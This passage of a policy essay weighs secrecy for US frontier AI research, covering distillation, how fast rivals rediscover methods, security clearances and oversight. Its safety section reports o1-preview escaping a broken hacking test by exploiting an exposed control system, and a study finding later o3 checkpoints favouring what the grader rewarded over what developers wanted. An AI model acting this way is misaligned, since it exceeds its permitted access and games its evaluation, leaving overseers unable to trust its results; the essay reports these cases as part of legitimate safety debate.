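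People also disagree about what keeps American models ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, well below what outsiders usually assumed. The mandatory testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would therefore not have applied to them. About 13,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in three months. That is a lot of chips, but a large Chinese company could plausibly get them. If Kaplan is right, a rival that learned Anthropic's methods might not need many more chips to use them, so the methods are well worth guarding.

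Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. This suggests that the United States could slow its rivals a good deal through chip controls, without making any research secret.

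The next year or two may provide a useful test. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a US license to use advanced chips in data centers that supply Chinese firms with a lot of computing power. If Chinese models fall further behind while security at American labs stays about the same, access to chips was probably the main constraint. If Chinese companies keep pace, either their own methods are improving quickly or they are getting American ones.

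### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets Chinese companies learn from American models without breaking into anything. It saves them much of the work of finding or writing good training examples. They still need chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and the answers don't reveal how the developer trained the stronger model.

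In a September 2026 advisory, US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to help them stop it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

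It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The labs could partly resolve this by comparing their records of queries from suspicious accounts with what later Chinese models became good at, or by blocking those accounts and seeing whether the next models improved more slowly.

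Distillation is a serious problem for plans that would keep weights and methods secret but let companies go on selling access, such as the Harris brothers' project. Any customer could use a model's answers to train a copy, and a careful one can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. A project could avoid this by selling no access, as Aschenbrenner expected would happen with the most advanced models, but it would give up a great deal of money.

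Secrecy can still be useful despite distillation, because nobody can copy the answers of a model they can't reach. A lab that used its strongest model only for its own research and sold weaker ones could stay ahead in research while competitors caught up with its products. Supporters of a government project care most about the research lead, because they expect AI to start improving itself.

### How long a secret would last

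A rough calculation shows how many years ahead better methods might put American labs. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold each year. Suppose a rival's worse methods mean it needs *G* times as much computing power as an American lab to build an equally good model. If it improves its methods sixfold a year without help, it will match today's American methods in log *G* / log 6 years.

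| Computing power the rival needs, compared with an American lab | Time to match today's American methods, improving sixfold a year | The same at half that pace (about 2.45 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times as much | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 times as much | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

At the sixfold rate, the 10- to 100-fold advantage that Aschenbrenner attributed to the labs' secrets would equal a lead of about 1.3 to 2.6 years.

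This calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that the rival's supply of chips stays the same. It also assumes that a rival working alone can improve as fast as the whole field. That probably overstates the rival's speed, because some companies in the field still publish their methods and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. The last column of the table allows for this. But a follower knows which results are possible, so it wastes less effort on dead ends, and it can also distill the leader's products.

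American labs would keep improving too. If both sides improved sixfold a year, a rival that needed 10 times the computing power would reach today's American level in 1.3 years, but the Americans would still be 1.3 years ahead. The times in the table therefore measure the length of the lead, and the rival would catch up only if it improved faster or the Americans slowed down.

Strict security could slow American AI development. If it reduced the American pace of improvement by a fraction *s*, the rival would catch up after the time in the table divided by *s*. With a tenfold advantage and a 10 percent slowdown, the rival would need about 13 years, long after superintelligence would arrive on Aschenbrenner's timeline. If security halved the American pace, the rival would need only 2.6 years. Advocates of secrecy can thus accept a small slowdown, but a large one could erase the lead they wanted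 to protect.

The visible gap suggests a much smaller advantage than 10 times. On the same assumptions, a 90-day lead would correspond to a factor of about 1.6, and a six-month lead to about 2.4. One of Reuters' sources mentioned the 90-day estimate when discussing the codebreaking pause. Supporters of secrecy would reply that the gap is small because American methods have leaked. Opponents think Chinese researchers are good at finding such methods themselves.

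The history of reasoning models supports the opponents of secrecy. OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, and published its main methods. DeepSeek may have had help from leaks or from American models' answers, but on the public evidence a valuable secret lasted only a few months. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption, which suggests that labs with similar tools often make similar discoveries at about the same time.

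AI can't yet reliably rediscover secret methods by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. So a lab that lacked an important method in the fall of 2026 still needed good researchers to find it. Models may soon be able to do this themselves, which could make secrets much harder to keep from anyone with enough chips.

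The labs already have the evidence to show how long their secrets last, because each knows when it discovered its most important methods. If several labs gave those dates in confidence to a trusted group, such as RAND, the group could work out how long a second lab usually takes to make the same discovery. A typical delay of three years would strongly support secrecy, while one of three months would suggest that most of the effort spent on secrecy was wasted.

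The most valuable targets for theft are also changing. According to Harris and Harris, training methods can matter as much as weights until AI systems do most of the research themselves, after which a stolen model can help develop its own successor. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that trend continues, guarding the weights will matter more each year, which would help the case for secrecy because weights are easier to protect than ideas. The Harris brothers note that a country with more chips would still keep some advantage after a theft, since it could run more copies of the model or let each one work longer on a problem.

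### The researchers a clearance rule would exclude

The biggest drawback of state secrecy would probably be the loss of researchers. A US security clearance is normally open only to American citizens. No lab has published an exact count of its foreign staff, but the Harris brothers' source estimated that well over half of the researchers were born abroad. Some may have become citizens since, so the share who could not apply for a clearance is probably smaller, though still likely large.

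By the earlier calculation, if a clearance rule removed half of a lab's researchers and its progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold advantage would disappear in 2.6 years. Progress might slow less than that, because chips also limit research and the remaining researchers would have more chips each. It might slow more if the people who left were among the best. Some of them would probably take what they knew to companies in other countries, where the American rules would no longer bind them.

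The Harris brothers would make exceptions for foreign researchers through the national laboratories' special authorization, and they expect many of the best to accept strict rules for the chance to work on superintelligence. Ding's case shows that a foreign researcher can be a risk, but a rule based on citizenship would exclude many people who have done nothing wrong and would miss American spies.

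Clearances also take time. Lehane complained of waits of a year or longer just to clear a company's premises. If a new researcher had to wait six months, the field's methods would improve by a factor of about 2.4 before that person could start on the most sensitive work. The delay would matter less for the labs' existing staff if they could keep working during their background checks.

Private vetting, as the Harris brothers propose, might well shorten the wait, but someone would still have to decide what to do with researchers who failed. Dismissing them would protect future secrets, but they would still know the labs' existing ones and would now have a grievance.

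A trial could give better figures than any of these estimates. A lab could put one research group under the proposed rules for six months, keep a similar group under the current ones, and compare how much each achieved and how many people quit. The government has some relevant experience from its nuclear weapons laboratories, though research there usually moves more slowly and fewer employers compete for the staff.

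Lawmakers could also get much of the security without the clearances. Mitch and colleagues studied seven sets of compulsory or voluntary security rules in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They describe mandatory standards and voluntary help for AI, and propose two options in between. Under one, federal agencies would buy AI only from developers who met security standards. Under the other, the industry would run its own certification program, with outside auditors and public notice of companies that broke the rules. They expect both to provide less security than mandatory standards but burden companies less.

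They rate mandatory standards as strict enough to defend against state attackers. If that is right, secrecy could be worth the loss of foreign staff only if it brought some further benefit, such as letting the government remove employees whom a company would rather keep.

### What would happen to safety research

Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find out whether models are safe. Some of this research needs only the access that any customer has and could continue as long as companies sold their models, but other studies need much more. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and found that later versions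 more often did what the grader rewarded. This comparison required access to the unfinished versions. If the government had classified them, Apollo's researchers would have needed clearances, and the agency in charge would have decided whether they could publish.

Much of what the labs know about their models' behavior is already secret. Harris and Harris describe a public case in which OpenAI's o1-preview got around a broken hacking test. The program it was supposed to attack failed to start, so the model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. Researchers privately told the brothers about many similar cases that the labs had not made public.

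Company secrecy can also discourage safety researchers from talking. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three of them for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates models. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whatever the reason for the firings, outside research depends on what companies allow, so classification would make an existing problem worse.

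Supporters argue that a government project could do more for safety than outsiders can. It could give cleared researchers full access to the strongest models, including the deliberately dangerous ones that Hammond wanted to study, and far more computing power than a university or nonprofit could afford. Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get a model to design a pathogen.

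This is a good argument for running a well-funded secret program alongside the public one, but a weak one for replacing public research. The Harris brothers report that nearly all the specialists they asked saw a significant chance that nobody could control superintelligence without major breakthroughs. If the specialists are right, the field needs as many capable people as it can get, including those who could never obtain a clearance. Researchers inside a secret project might also share their managers' blind spots, with nobody outside to correct them.

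The labs and the government's own testers could show how much outside research contributes by publishing how many serious flaws outsiders found in each model after its release that the company's staff had missed. If outsiders rarely found anything new, secrecy would do little harm to safety, but if they often did, a secret project would need another way to catch such flaws.

### Who would control the technology

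The remaining drawback, which is harder to measure, is that secrecy gives power to whoever decides what others may know. If the government classified frontier research, a few officials would learn what the most advanced models could do long before Congress or the public did. They could hide a dangerous failure or use a model for domestic surveillance, and an employee who revealed either could go to prison.

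The June 2026 order against Anthropic makes this fear more concrete. Officials may have been right about the danger, but the public could not tell whether they were, and classification would make such cases normal.

The supporters' best answer is that company secrecy also concentrates power, with fewer checks, since voters can't remove a chief executive. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on employees they suspected of talking to the government, so even officials with a legitimate reason to know about a danger might not hear of it. The brothers admit that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for superintelligence. They want several leaders to approve major decisions, and they want a plan for eventually sharing what the project produces with ordinary Americans.

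The success of such rules would depend a good deal on who enforced them. A committee whose members all report to the president could approve anything the president wanted. Independent inspectors with full access and a duty to inform leaders of both parties in Congress would be a much stronger check, and the government could require private labs to accept them too. Congress could test this kind of oversight on a small scale by asking for the evidence behind the June order, even in a closed session. If officials refused to show it to members with a legal right to see classified information, lawmakers would have good reason to doubt that they could supervise a far more secret project.
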